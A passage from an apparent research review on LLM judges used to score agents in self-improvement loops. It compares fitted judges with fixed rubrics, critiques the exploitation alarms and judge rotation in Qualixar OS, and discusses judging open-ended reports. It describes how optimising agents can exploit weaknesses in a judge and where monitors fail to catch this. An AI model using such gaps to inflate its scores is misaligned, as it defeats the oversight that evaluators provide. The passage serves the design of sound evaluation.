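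It is uncertain how much better the fitted judge is than a fixed rubric. In a separate series of searches with the same tasks and number of rounds, an agent guided by a fitted judge averaged only 0.70 on the original tasks and 0.69 on new ones, about the same as the fixed rubric in the table. Teng and colleagues didn't repeat the fixed-rubric condition in that series, so there is no direct comparison. The fitted judge also overrated complete failures, a weakness that a longer search might exploit. In two sets of 500 runs, it gave them average scores of 0.40 and 0.30, while the fixed-rubric judge gave them 0.15. This did little harm here because there were only 15 and 22 such failures.

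The judge is probably harder to exploit because it learned the benchmark's scoring rule. It predicted rewards just as well with the language model switched off, using only the code it had accumulated. The shopping benchmark calculates its reward from product attributes and price, which a program can largely work out from the agent's actions. In a second test, where the agent pushed a block onto a target, the fitted judge reconstructed the scoring formula exactly. A judge of written reports would have no such formula to learn.

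### Rotating judges and automatic alarms

A system can also watch for exploitation while the agent runs and change the judge when signs of it appear. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that runs teams of agents and monitors four warning signs: unusual patterns of agreement between judges, a gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy, scores that rise faster than expected, and agent designs that become too alike. The software switches to another judge model if the risk is medium, and discards the round and repeats it with a new panel if the risk is high.

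Bhardwaj reports no test of whether the alarms detect exploitation, so their use for that purpose is still a proposal. A preliminary trial of the self-improvement loop, using a simplified simulation on ten tasks, found no improvement for the alarms to protect. The average score went from 0.564 to 0.519 over three rounds, a change that could be due to chance.

The agreement alarm's definition is also flawed. The alarm is meant to sound when judges give an output very different scores, but it triggers when entropy is below 0.3, and entropy is low when judges agree. With five equally weighted judges, one dissenting vote puts the entropy at 0.5 or more. As written, the alarm would sound whenever the judges were unanimous, even if the work was good.

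A corrected alarm could catch outputs that exploit one judge and not the others. It would miss errors that all the judges share, because the judges would still agree. Of the four signs, only the comparison of confidence with accuracy uses information that doesn't come from the judges, and it requires known outcomes. Rotating judges has the same limit as using a panel, because anything that raises scores from every judge is still rewarded each time.

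### Work without a single right answer

Commit-first judging needs an answer the judge can match, and fitted judges need outcomes to learn from. Taken as a whole, a report on the heat-pump market provides neither, but some parts of it can be checked. For example, a judge could look up 2025 sales in a cited source, write down the figure, and only then see the sentence that cites the source. This should catch the unsupported citations that the original judge rewarded, and it would be worth testing under optimisation.

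The same approach could backfire on the rest of the report. If the judge first outlines what a good report should cover and then grades candidates against that outline, it would favour reports like the one it would have written, which builds self-preference into the method. An evaluator from the same family would probably write a similar outline, so the two judges' scores could become more closely linked than before. Developers still need people to rate the choices of emphasis and interpretation in at least a sample of the finished reports.
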